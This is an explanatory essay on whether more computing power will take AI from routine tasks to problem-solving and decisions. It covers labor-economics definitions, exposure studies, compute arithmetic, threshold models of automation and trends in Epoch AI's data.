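# Whether more computing power takes AI from routine tasks to problem-solving and decisions: the argument and the trend evidence

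## What routine tasks, problem-solving, decisions and compute are

According to many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), computers first took over repetitive work that follows fixed rules, and growing computing power and better models are now enabling them to solve problems. The forecasts place everyday decisions next, such as whether to renew a prescription or approve a loan. They rest on several premises about machines and work, and their terms come from different fields. "Routine" has a narrower meaning in labor economics than in ordinary speech. "Compute" is engineers' shorthand for the amount of calculation a system performs. "Decision" is as much a term of law and management as of computer science, because a decision needs someone with the authority to make it.

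### Routine and non-routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) wanted to explain why firms that bought computers also hired more educated workers. They broke jobs down into tasks, such as moving an object or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of these a computer could perform. Their model of a computer was the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched on cards. A modern computer is vastly faster, but in their account it also carries out stored instructions that fix in advance what it will do in each situation.

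Autor and colleagues call a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if people do not understand the rules well enough to put them into code. They also divide tasks into manual work and work with information, which economists usually call cognitive, and make a prediction for each of the four combinations.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
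| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, testing hypotheses, managing others. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way. |

To test their predictions, Autor and colleagues matched US government job descriptions with employment records from 1960 to 1998. They ranked jobs by how much they involved each kind of task, using a scale that put the average worker in 1960 at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average had risen to the 59th percentile for non-routine analytic tasks and fallen to the 44th for routine cognitive ones. The link with computer use was weak in the 1960s, before most industries had computers, and the shifts were largest where computers spread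 fastest. This is a correlation, and Autor and colleagues acknowledged that the ideal experiment would need two identical economies, only one of which gets cheap computers. But the same shifts appeared at every level of education, so a better-educated workforce is a poor alternative explanation.

The boundary between the two columns is based on a remark by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." He observed that schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. A programmer who automates a task with written rules has to specify every step, branch and exception, and cannot do that for a skill nobody can spell out. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox. It is why Autor and colleagues classed driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check as non-routine, although most adults do both without much effort.

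Engineers had two ways around the limit, though neither gave a computer the tacit skill. They could simplify the surroundings, for example by having every windshield reach the robot in the same position. They could also leave out the parts of a job that were hard to program. The cash machine took over much of the bank teller's work, although it could not verify a signature or make conversation.

### Systems that learn from examples

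To build a program that reads checks using machine learning, a developer collects many thousands of images of handwritten digits, each labeled with the correct answer, instead of trying to describe the shape of a 7. The developer then runs a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the answers. The finished program can read handwriting that was not among the examples. It applies a rule that nobody wrote and that is hard to work out from the numbers.

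Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, think this ability to learn inductively sets AI apart from earlier machines, and judge that it has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox". *LAIbor Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), makes the same distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. In medical diagnosis, for example, an older statistical system could estimate with growing precision how much each of ten symptoms chosen by its designers mattered, while a learning system can also discover that an eleventh matters. The drawback, as Autor and Thompson point out, is that the tacit knowledge is now held by the machine, which in almost all cases cannot make it explicit to people.

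In a 2003 footnote, Autor and colleagues described neural networks as a technology under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution. They also called the need for explicit instructions a constraint "at present".

In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) write that some non-routine cognitive tasks have in effect become "routine", since models can follow implicit rules learned from data. They conclude that the old distinction between routine and non-routine tasks is no longer enough to predict which work AI will affect. Keeping the original meaning of "routine" is less confusing. People still can't write out the rules for reading a scrawled check, just as they couldn't in 2003, so the task remains non-routine. But we can no longer infer that computers can't do a task because it is non-routine.

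### Which work is exposed

Once AI no longer needed written rules, economists needed another way to estimate which jobs it could affect. Exposure studies rate each task in a list of occupational tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used O\*NET, a US database of 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. It defined a task as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs to do it, at equal quality. Human raters and OpenAI's model GPT-4 both labeled tasks as unexposed, exposed to a language model alone, or exposed only with additional software built on the model.

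On average, about 15% of an occupation's tasks were exposed to the model alone. When tasks that needed extra software counted for half, 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. Exposure rose with pay. It also varied with the preparation an occupation needs, averaging 6% by the human ratings in occupations that need little or none, such as dishwashing, 47% in those that typically need a bachelor's degree, and 43% in the group that includes lawyers and pharmacists. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) used a different measure on 708 occupations and also found a strong positive correlation between exposure and wages. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the various measures and found that they converge on high-wage jobs.

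Earlier forecasts reached different conclusions. In the best known, Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk from computerization. Their scores for occupations correlate slightly negatively with the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues once other measures are held constant. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, say the newer findings upended the view that technology mainly threatens routine work.

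That overstates the reversal. In Eloundou and colleagues' regressions, exposure rises with an occupation's routine cognitive content and falls with its routine manual content. Language models apply to desk work, including the routine part that ordinary software could already do. The same study found lower exposure in occupations where science and critical thinking matter most, and higher exposure where programming and writing do. So the 2023 raters considered well-paid work exposed, but they did not think its hardest reasoning was the exposed part.

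The ratings are also opinions. The human raters knew language models well but came from few of the occupations they were judging, and they chose the same label as GPT-4 only about two-thirds of the time. One source of disagreement was that both tended to have trouble with tasks where a regulation or norm calls for human judgment. This is particularly relevant to the forecast because Eloundou and colleagues give making decisions as an example. The ratings also leave out cost, law and custom, which affect whether firms adopt the technology, and a worker still does a task that takes half as long.

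### Problem-solving and decisions

Problem-solving means reaching a goal by finding steps that were not given in advance. Only some non-routine work is problem-solving. Recognizing a friend in a baby photograph is non-routine because nobody can state the rules for doing it, but the viewer does not search for a sequence of steps. Whether a task is problem-solving also depends on what the solver already knows. Long multiplication, for example, stops being problem-solving once a child has learned the method.

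Gupta and Kumar use a similar contrast to define AI agents, systems that take actions with outside tools. An agent in their sense receives a goal, such as finding the unusual indemnity clauses in a lease and proposing changes, and chooses which tools to use and in what order. Earlier automation received a specified task and returned control when it finished.

A decision is a choice that takes effect. It requires finding an answer, such as which option is best, and having the authority to act on it, with consequences for someone. The same program output can be information or a decision, depending on how it is used. When a bank's software shows a credit score to a loan officer, it supplies information, but if the score triggers a refusal letter, the bank has handed the decision to the software.

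People can also have the ability to do a task without the authority to do it. Autor and Thompson note that rules frequently bar nurse practitioners and physician assistants from diagnosing complex conditions. Even if an AI tool could help them diagnose well, they would need a wider legal scope of practice before they could use it that way. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, apply the distinction to firms, which may use AI tools heavily without delegating any economically meaningful choice to them. They want people to keep responsibility for goals, limits, exceptions and the final override, but this proposal for organizing work is not evidence of how firms behave.

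A routine decision, in the everyday sense of "routine", is a frequent choice within set limits that has consequences for someone. It need not be a routine task, because people can make a choice every day and still be unable to write down how they make it.

### Repetitive, easy and routine

In economics, a "routine" task need not be frequent or easy, as the word suggests in ordinary speech. Calculating the date of Easter is routine because a short set of written rules settles it, even though it comes up only once a year. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand is also routine, though it is laborious and easy to get wrong. A courier who drives the same streets every morning does non-routine work, even though it is repetitive.

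Autor and Thompson found the same independence in wages. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the US. For accounting clerks, these were mostly the simple parts of the job, such as filing and basic arithmetic, so the remaining work demanded more expertise. Their wages rose 39% and their employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks' routine tasks, tracking stock and computing prices, had been the expert part of the job. Once scanners and software took over those tasks, more people could do the remaining work, and wages fell 13% while employment grew 175%.

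Six cases show how the definitions apply.

| Task | Can someone write out the rules in full? | Must the steps be found? | Does the result bind or affect someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | Yes | No | No |
| Driving a truck | No | Occasionally, as when a road is closed | Yes, through safety |
| Sorting support requests | For clear requests only | Rarely | Slightly, through delay |
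| Proving a theorem | Not rules that finish in usable time | Yes | No |
| Renewing a prescription | For most of it | Rarely | Yes |
| Approving a loan | Yes, if the lender uses a fixed scorecard | For unusual applicants | Yes |

Truck driving shows why the date of a classification matters. Autor and colleagues classified it as a non-routine manual task and expected computers to have little effect on it. The classification still holds, because nobody has written out the rules of driving, but they based their expectation on computers that needed such rules.

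Routing support requests is non-routine work, but it is frequent, mostly easy and involves very little problem-solving. A rule can send every message that contains the word "refund" to the billing team, but it will misdirect a customer who writes that they do not want a refund, and no list of keywords anticipates every such sentence. A model that has learned from past messages handles many of these without any search for steps.

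The theorem creates a problem for the definition of "routine" unless the definition covers only rules that finish in usable time, a boundary that moves a little whenever computers get faster. A simple written procedure can find a proof of any provable statement in a formal system by generating every possible proof in order of length and checking each one. Without the time limit, proving theorems would therefore count as routine, even though the number of candidates grows so fast that no computer could get through them for any theorem of interest. Mathematicians and learning systems get results by picking promising steps and ignoring nearly all the others.

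Renewing a prescription is close to the opposite of proving a theorem. Much of the work is checking that the drug and dose are right, that the patient's last visit was recent enough, and that no new medicine interacts with the old one. A careful pharmacist could write down how to do most of this, though perhaps not how to notice that a patient's passing complaint is a side effect. Renewal is a decision because a patient will take the drug and the law restricts who may authorize it, whereas proving a theorem requires no license. Pilot schemes in Utah have begun to relax that restriction for AI.

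Approving a loan with a fixed scorecard involves no problem-solving. The clerk or computer adds up points and compares the total with a threshold, though a refusal may still prevent the applicant from buying a house. The forecast's usual order, from routine tasks through problem-solving to decisions, therefore doesn't rank them by difficulty. For decades, rule-following software has been able to make some decisions, and some of the hardest problems do not end in a decision.

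### How a language model uses compute

Most of the systems in these forecasts are language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The function's output depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them.

The model's parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and a procedure compares the prediction with the actual token, then shifts each parameter slightly to make the actual token more probable. The predictions improve over trillions of tokens. Because grammar, facts and patterns of argument all help to predict text, the parameters come to encode much of each. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and human ratings. They also use reinforcement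 learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

After that, the parameters usually stay fixed. Using the finished model is called inference. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete.

Both stages consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and engineers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one such operation on two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. (The similar-looking FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.) A common rule of thumb gives the totals for a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text:

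- training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*
- inference compute ≈ 2 × *N* for each token the model reads or writes

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes three times as much compute per token because it also involves working out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much calculation as making the prediction. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so only that fraction counts.

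Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second without pause would need 190 years to do this, and 10,000 such chips would need a week. Writing an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one chip could do in a fifth of a second. The model is trained once but runs inference every time someone asks a question, so a popular model can eventually use more compute for inference than for training, in this example after about 30 billion answers. Inference compute per question is also adjustable. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about fifty times as much as one that writes 1,000.

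A model can become more capable through more compute or through algorithmic progress, which means better methods and data that give the same capability for less compute. If a new training method needs only 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a result that used to take 3 × 10²⁴, the developer can use less compute for the same result or use the original amount to get a better model. From outside, the improvement looks the same as if the developer had tripled the hardware. Developers usually change their methods and the amount of compute together, so it is hard to say how much of any advance came from the hardware.

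Researchers measure capability with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, such as exam questions with an answer key or programming jobs with automatic tests. Benchmarks favor tasks whose results are easy to check. They can also mislead if the questions were in the model's training text, because the model may then reproduce answers from that text.

Drawing conclusions about work from a benchmark score requires further assumptions, and Gupta and Kumar's are unusually easy to see. They rate AI at 0.93 out of 1 on written expression, citing GPT-4's results on the bar exam and a finance exam. They then lower a task's score by 30%, a figure they chose themselves, if its description contains a word such as "prescribe", "diagnose" or "certify", to allow for legal accountability.

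## The argument from more compute to a wider range of tasks

Forecasts that AI will progress from routine tasks to problem-solving and then to decisions seldom spell out every step. Written in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The compute available for AI keeps growing and getting cheaper.
2. More compute makes models more capable.
3. The added capability includes problem-solving.
4. It carries over from tests to real work.
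5. It extends to decisions, and people are willing to hand those decisions over.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones, so the conclusion is less certain than any single premise. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole argument about a 33% chance. The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Chip prices show how fast compute is getting cheaper, but not whether a hospital will let software renew prescriptions.

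### The bitter lesson

In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the exponential fall in the cost of computation. The available compute hardly changes during a typical research project, so researchers improve their programs by building in what they know about the problem. Over a longer period, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use all of it overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge.

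Sutton's main examples come from games and perception. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through huge numbers of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. Go programs succeeded 20 years later by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two techniques that keep improving however much compute they receive.

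This is good evidence that methods that use a lot of compute tend to outperform other methods on a given problem, but we can't use it to predict which problem they will solve next. In all the examples, success was also easy to measure, for example by checking who won the game or whether a transcript matched the recording. Extra attempts were useful because each one could be scored, and much office work has no such score.

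Other early versions of the argument used the human brain as a target. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) observed that AI tends to improve as fast as its researchers' hardware does, and predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil reasoned similarly in 1999, when he put the brain at about 10¹⁶ operations per second and forecast human-level AI for 2029.

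Matching the brain's compute has not been enough for AI to match people at many tasks. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, similar to one data-center chip, and about 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over the first 30 years of life. The frontier models of 2024 already equaled or exceeded this total and had seen far more data, but people still did better at those tasks. Erdil concludes that the brain has better algorithms for them. So making models more capable depends partly on better methods, as well as on more compute.

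### Thresholds in compute

More recent versions are mathematical models in which every task has a compute requirement. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, combines compute and methods into one quantity for the largest training run:

effective compute = quality of methods × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that AI trained with 10³² FLOP, using 2020 methods, could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and that readily performing 100% would take 10³⁶ FLOP. "Readily" means that the necessary changes to workflows would be profitable and would take less than a year. Because both estimates assume 2020 methods, better methods count as extra compute.

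Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the 10,000-fold gap between those figures is weak. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor, GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size would cross the gap, which implies a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of human brain size and IQ suggest a factor nearer 100. He considers any factor from 10 to 100,000,000 plausible. He also assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough even with 2020 methods, and he does not model data as a separate input.

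Davidson's thresholds concern the compute needed to train a model. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look instead at the compute a machine uses to perform a task. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task people can.) They divide work into pieces much smaller than the tasks in occupational databases. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and understanding a student's question. Each piece has a complexity *i*, and an index *I* marks the limit of what machines can do at a given time:

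machines can perform task *i* if *i* < *I*

The index grows exponentially, in line with past growth in computing. How much work machines can do therefore depends on how tasks are distributed along the complexity scale. If human work has a maximum complexity because the brain's capacity is finite, machines reach that maximum on a definite date. In Korinek and Suh's scenario where this takes 20 years, machines become able to do another 5% of all tasks each year. If the scale has no upper limit, the share of tasks left to people can shrink by a constant percentage each year without ever reaching zero. Korinek and Suh chose both distributions to illustrate possible futures and did not estimate either from data on real tasks.

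Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, brings in costs and separates compute from methods. In his model the amount of a task that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is human labor, *Q* is the compute devoted to the task, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of labor, say an hour. A firm that pays a wage *w* per hour and a price *p* per unit of compute saves money by automating if

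*p* × *α* < *w*

Dividing by *p* gives *α* < *w*/*p*, so the threshold is the wage divided by the price of compute, and it rises as compute gets cheaper. Better methods help by lowering *α*. If nobody knows how to make a computer do the task, *α* is infinite and cheaper compute makes no difference. Restrepo assumes that every *α* eventually becomes finite, which is his definition of AGI. His conclusion that AI will take over all the work essential to growth depends on that assumption.

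### A worked example

Suppose that each of three tasks costs an employer $30 an hour in wages, and that a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP. The threshold is then 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per hour of work replaced. The requirements in the table are invented and follow the order in the forecast: a mostly routine task, then problem-solving, then a decision.

| Task | FLOP to replace an hour of work | Cost now | Fall in cost needed | Wait if only chips improve | Wait if methods improve too |
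|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting support requests | 3 × 10¹⁷ | $0.30 | None | None | None |
| Finding faults in software | 3 × 10²⁰ | $300 | Tenfold | 5.8 years | 0.9 years |
| Deciding unusual loan applications | 3 × 10²¹ | $3,000 | Hundredfold | 11.5 years | 1.8 years |

The number of years a given fall in cost takes is the logarithm of that fall divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement. If chips deliver 1.49 times as much calculation per dollar each year, a tenfold fall takes log 10 ÷ log 1.49, or about 5.8 years. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which reflects both chips and methods, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes less than 11 months.

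These waits depend heavily on which rate applies. The 13-fold figure describes the price of scores that some model had already reached, so it is a reasonable guide to how quickly an expensive ability becomes cheap, but a poor guide to when a model will first have that ability. In Restrepo's terms, it applies only once *α* is finite.

Higher wages also shorten the wait. If the software engineer earns $150 an hour instead of $30, the cost of compute has to fall only by half, which takes 1.7 years with better chips alone. Two tasks that need the same amount of compute can therefore cross the threshold years apart, with the better-paid one crossing first. In Restrepo's full model, the wage and the price of compute also change as automation spreads, so these waiting times are only approximate.

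We can learn little about the top of the scale from the brain, because estimates of its computing power vary so widely. Moravec, in *The Universal Robot* (1991), put the whole brain at 10¹³ operations per second, while the estimates Restrepo cites go up to 10¹⁸. By the same arithmetic, computing power takes 29 years to grow from the lower figure to the higher one at the rate for chips, and four and a half years at the faster rate.

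The argument also simplifies by assuming that a firm either automates a task or leaves it alone. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model firms that choose how accurate a system to pay for. Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, so it is often cheapest to buy a less accurate system and have people handle what it gets wrong. Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 tasks involving computer vision, using a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurate the work must be. They found that firms acting alone could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of these tasks' labor costs, mostly by automating part of a task. The share rises sharply if one system can serve the whole economy. In the example above, a company might automate the clear support requests years before the confusing ones.

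### Whether tasks form a single ladder

The table put a decision above problem-solving, and problem-solving above routine work, only because the requirements were chosen that way. The threshold models allow other orders. A bank that decides loans with a fixed scorecard needs only a few hundred operations per applicant, so that decision would rank at the bottom. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by their difficulty for machines, and warn that this often differs from their difficulty for people. Adding two numbers takes a basic computer one FLOP, but they think a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

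*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), which presents a similar model of automation and growth, lists the lack of a distinction between routine and non-routine tasks among the model's limitations. Forecasters have added the familiar sequence from routine tasks to problem-solving and decisions, presumably because it matches how people learn. A trainee does simple, repetitive work first, then harder cases, and makes decisions after years of experience.

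Moravec gave the classic reason to doubt that machines follow the same path. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he pointed out that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this difference, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made us extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in *The Universal Robot* he argued that people are not very good at it.

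Moravec saw no conflict between the paradox and the argument from compute. In a 1997 passage that *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces, he imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Davidson uses the same landscape to explain his model, with AI as a rising tide. In this picture, AI keeps improving, but it can prove theorems well before it can handle a conversation with an upset customer. In a 1998 book chapter, Moravec estimated that chess machines had become world champions with about a thirtieth of a human brain's processing power, and he expected more common skills to need more.

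Erdil used this reasoning in December 2024 to predict which tasks AI would automate early. His list included the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing novels and music, and substantial parts of senior management. He expected the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to be automated later. His prediction about mathematics has held up so far. AI has since helped mathematicians prove results that had been open for decades.

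Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, worked out what such an order would mean for automation. He assumed that replacing an hour of work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP if the work is cognitive and 10²¹ if it is physical. With a billion hours to replace and compute growing by about 22% a year, there would be enough compute to replace the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. The order is more credible than the dates, because Bara starts with a world supply of 10²² FLOP per year, while Restrepo puts current capacity at 10²¹ per second, or about 3 × 10²⁸ per year. On Restrepo's figure, there would be enough compute for the cognitive work from the start and for the physical work in about 17 years.

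AI might prove theorems before it handles invoices reliably because some results are easier to check than others. The split between mental and physical work doesn't explain this order, since both tasks are desk work. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts, but a program can check each one. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is more than 99%, and the failed attempts use only compute. Suppose another model processes invoices correctly 99% of the time and nobody checks them. The chance that a batch of 100 contains no mistakes is only 37%. The invoice model is far more accurate on each attempt, but an employer would still need someone to look for its mistakes.

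In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about his report, Davidson says the features of a task that favor AI include answers that are easier to verify than to produce, plentiful training data, a benefit from memorizing a lot of information, and limited harm from mistakes. A task can have any of these features without being easy for people. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) built a model in which data specific to each task determines how fast automation advances. Firms produce this data as a by-product of their work, so automation may advance quickly in sectors that already have a lot of data and slowly elsewhere, whatever the price of compute.

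### Objections to the paradox

Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers are interested in tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing soccer, or the reverse, such as searching the web. They pay less attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving out those two groups makes human and machine difficulty look like opposites.

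Narayanan is right that the paradox is not a law, and that nobody should assume a task will be easy for AI because people find it hard. But the objection to ranking tasks on a single scale of difficulty requires only enough exceptions to show that human difficulty is a poor guide to what machines will do next, and his own examples provide some. Even if difficulty for people and difficulty for AI turned out to be unrelated, the forecast's sequence from routine tasks to problem-solving and decisions would still be unfounded.

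Narayanan also disputes that reasoning is easy for machines. He separates closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, from open ones such as law, where a program cannot write millions of arguments and learn immediately which were good. The recent mathematical results count against his broader view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, but they fit this distinction because a computer can check a formal proof. A model might therefore get much better at solving problems with checkable answers without improving nearly as much at problems such as planning a merger or settling a dispute between neighbors.

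One of his examples supports the argument from compute. Computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, but they needed graphics chips to make them work. Progress on a task can therefore seem stalled, and the task can then suddenly become feasible when enough compute is available.

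### What survives if the order is different

The claims that compute will keep growing and that it improves models don't depend on the order in which AI becomes able to do tasks. The threshold condition doesn't either, because it applies to each task separately. If the cost of using AI to replace an hour of some kind of work is finite and keeps falling, it will eventually drop below the wage, whether that work is filing or theoretical physics. The range of tasks AI can do may therefore widen much as the forecast predicts, but in an irregular order.

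Without a single ladder of difficulty, we can't infer one ability from another, so tests of difficult work can't replace tests of real work. On such a ladder, a system that has reached a high rung must have passed all the lower ones, so a proof of a famous conjecture would show that office work was within reach. Without the ladder, the proof is evidence about mathematics and perhaps about other work with checkable answers. Likewise, a model that makes mistakes in a spreadsheet may still be close to solving a hard research problem.

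Estimates of speed become less certain too. Davidson concedes in his post that some of his evidence for a small gap between partial and full automation, including the comparisons of brain size, treats intelligence as a single scale. If AI is much better suited to some tasks than others, it could automate the first 20% of tasks long before it is close to automating the rest. As a historical parallel, he says we may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, when most of them farmed, with machines that were nowhere near able to do the rest.

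Decisions fit the threshold models least well, because a decision requires authority as well as ability. Korinek and Suh allow that society may keep some work for people even when machines could do it, and mention judges, priests and lawmakers. Restrepo treats a preference for people as a higher compute requirement, reasoning that an extremely good AI therapist or doctor would persuade most of us. That may be true of services we choose for ourselves, but a judge's authority comes from the law, so more compute would not give it to an AI.

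Davidson separates what AI could do from what it is actually used for. In his post he guesses that about three years will pass between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He also guesses that, if the AI is safe, its use would take around ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, partly because people will be cautious about letting it make decisions. Cheaper compute can still help indirectly, for example by allowing more checks and a longer record of trial decisions, but someone has to judge whether that record is good enough.

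## How fast computing power for AI is growing, and what could slow it

The first premise is that the compute available for AI keeps growing and getting cheaper. Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which maintains databases of AI models, chips and data centers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a summary from November 2026, gives these rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
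| Compute used to train a frontier language model, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training one | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Compute per dollar spent on AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

The computing power used to train AI has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and researchers use it as a common unit because data centers contain different kinds of chips.

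The price of computing power is falling more slowly and less steadily than its quantity is growing. Compute per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell. For developers who rent AI chips, the hourly price rose about 30% in early 2026 because supply was tight, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

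### How researchers estimate training compute

If a developer publishes a model's number of parameters (*N*) and number of training tokens (*D*), anyone can estimate the training compute in FLOP with the rule of thumb 6 × *N* × *D*. Another method uses the hardware and the training time. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 60 days at 30% of their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, estimates labeled "confident" should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30.

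Many companies now publish neither set of numbers, so researchers estimate compute from indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the company's suggestion that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The plausible range was from about a third of that figure to three times that figure. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch inferred the compute from the model's benchmark scores. Such an estimate may help show how compute has grown, but using it as evidence that more compute raises scores would be circular.

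Errors this large affect the long-run growth rate less than the estimate for any single model. If Epoch AI's estimates for the newest models were too high or too low by a factor of three, the average growth since 2020 would be about 4 or 6 times a year instead of 5. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is also 4 to 6 times a year.

The last two years are much harder to judge because Epoch has had little data on closed models since early 2025. As of September 2026, the largest training run it knew of was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend has continued, someone should have trained a model with about ten times as much compute by the end of 2026, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

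The trend also describes the largest models, which are not always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it had found a way to improve models with less compute in the last stages of training. Epoch expected the old trend to resume once developers had scaled up those stages. Epoch also noted that training compute is becoming hard to define. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one.

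### More chips, better chips and longer runs

The compute in a training run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, attributes most of the growth since 2018 to the number of chips.

A rough calculation gives the same answer. Epoch AI found in a study of 38 models that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Nvidia's B100 chip had about 1.7 times the performance of the H100 and arrived a year and a half later, which is also growth of about 1.4 times a year. To reach fivefold growth overall, developers must have used about 2.5 times as many chips each year. This also fits the cost figure, because running 2.5 times as many chips for 1.4 times as long costs 3.5 times as much if the price of an hour on one chip stays the same.

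### Why runs longer than about nine months do not pay

Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. Starting the training run earlier allows more time for calculation, but it also commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, the useful compute from a run of *t* years is proportional to

*t* × *e*^(−*gt*)

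which is greatest when *t* = 1/*g*. In its study of run lengths, Epoch assumed that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much per dollar. Then *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's 90% interval for this limit runs from 6 to 14 months, mainly because the pace of improvement in methods is so uncertain.

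A run slightly over the limit loses little useful compute. By the same formula, a 12-month run that ends on the release date delivers about 6% less than the ideal run, while an 18-month run delivers 30% less.

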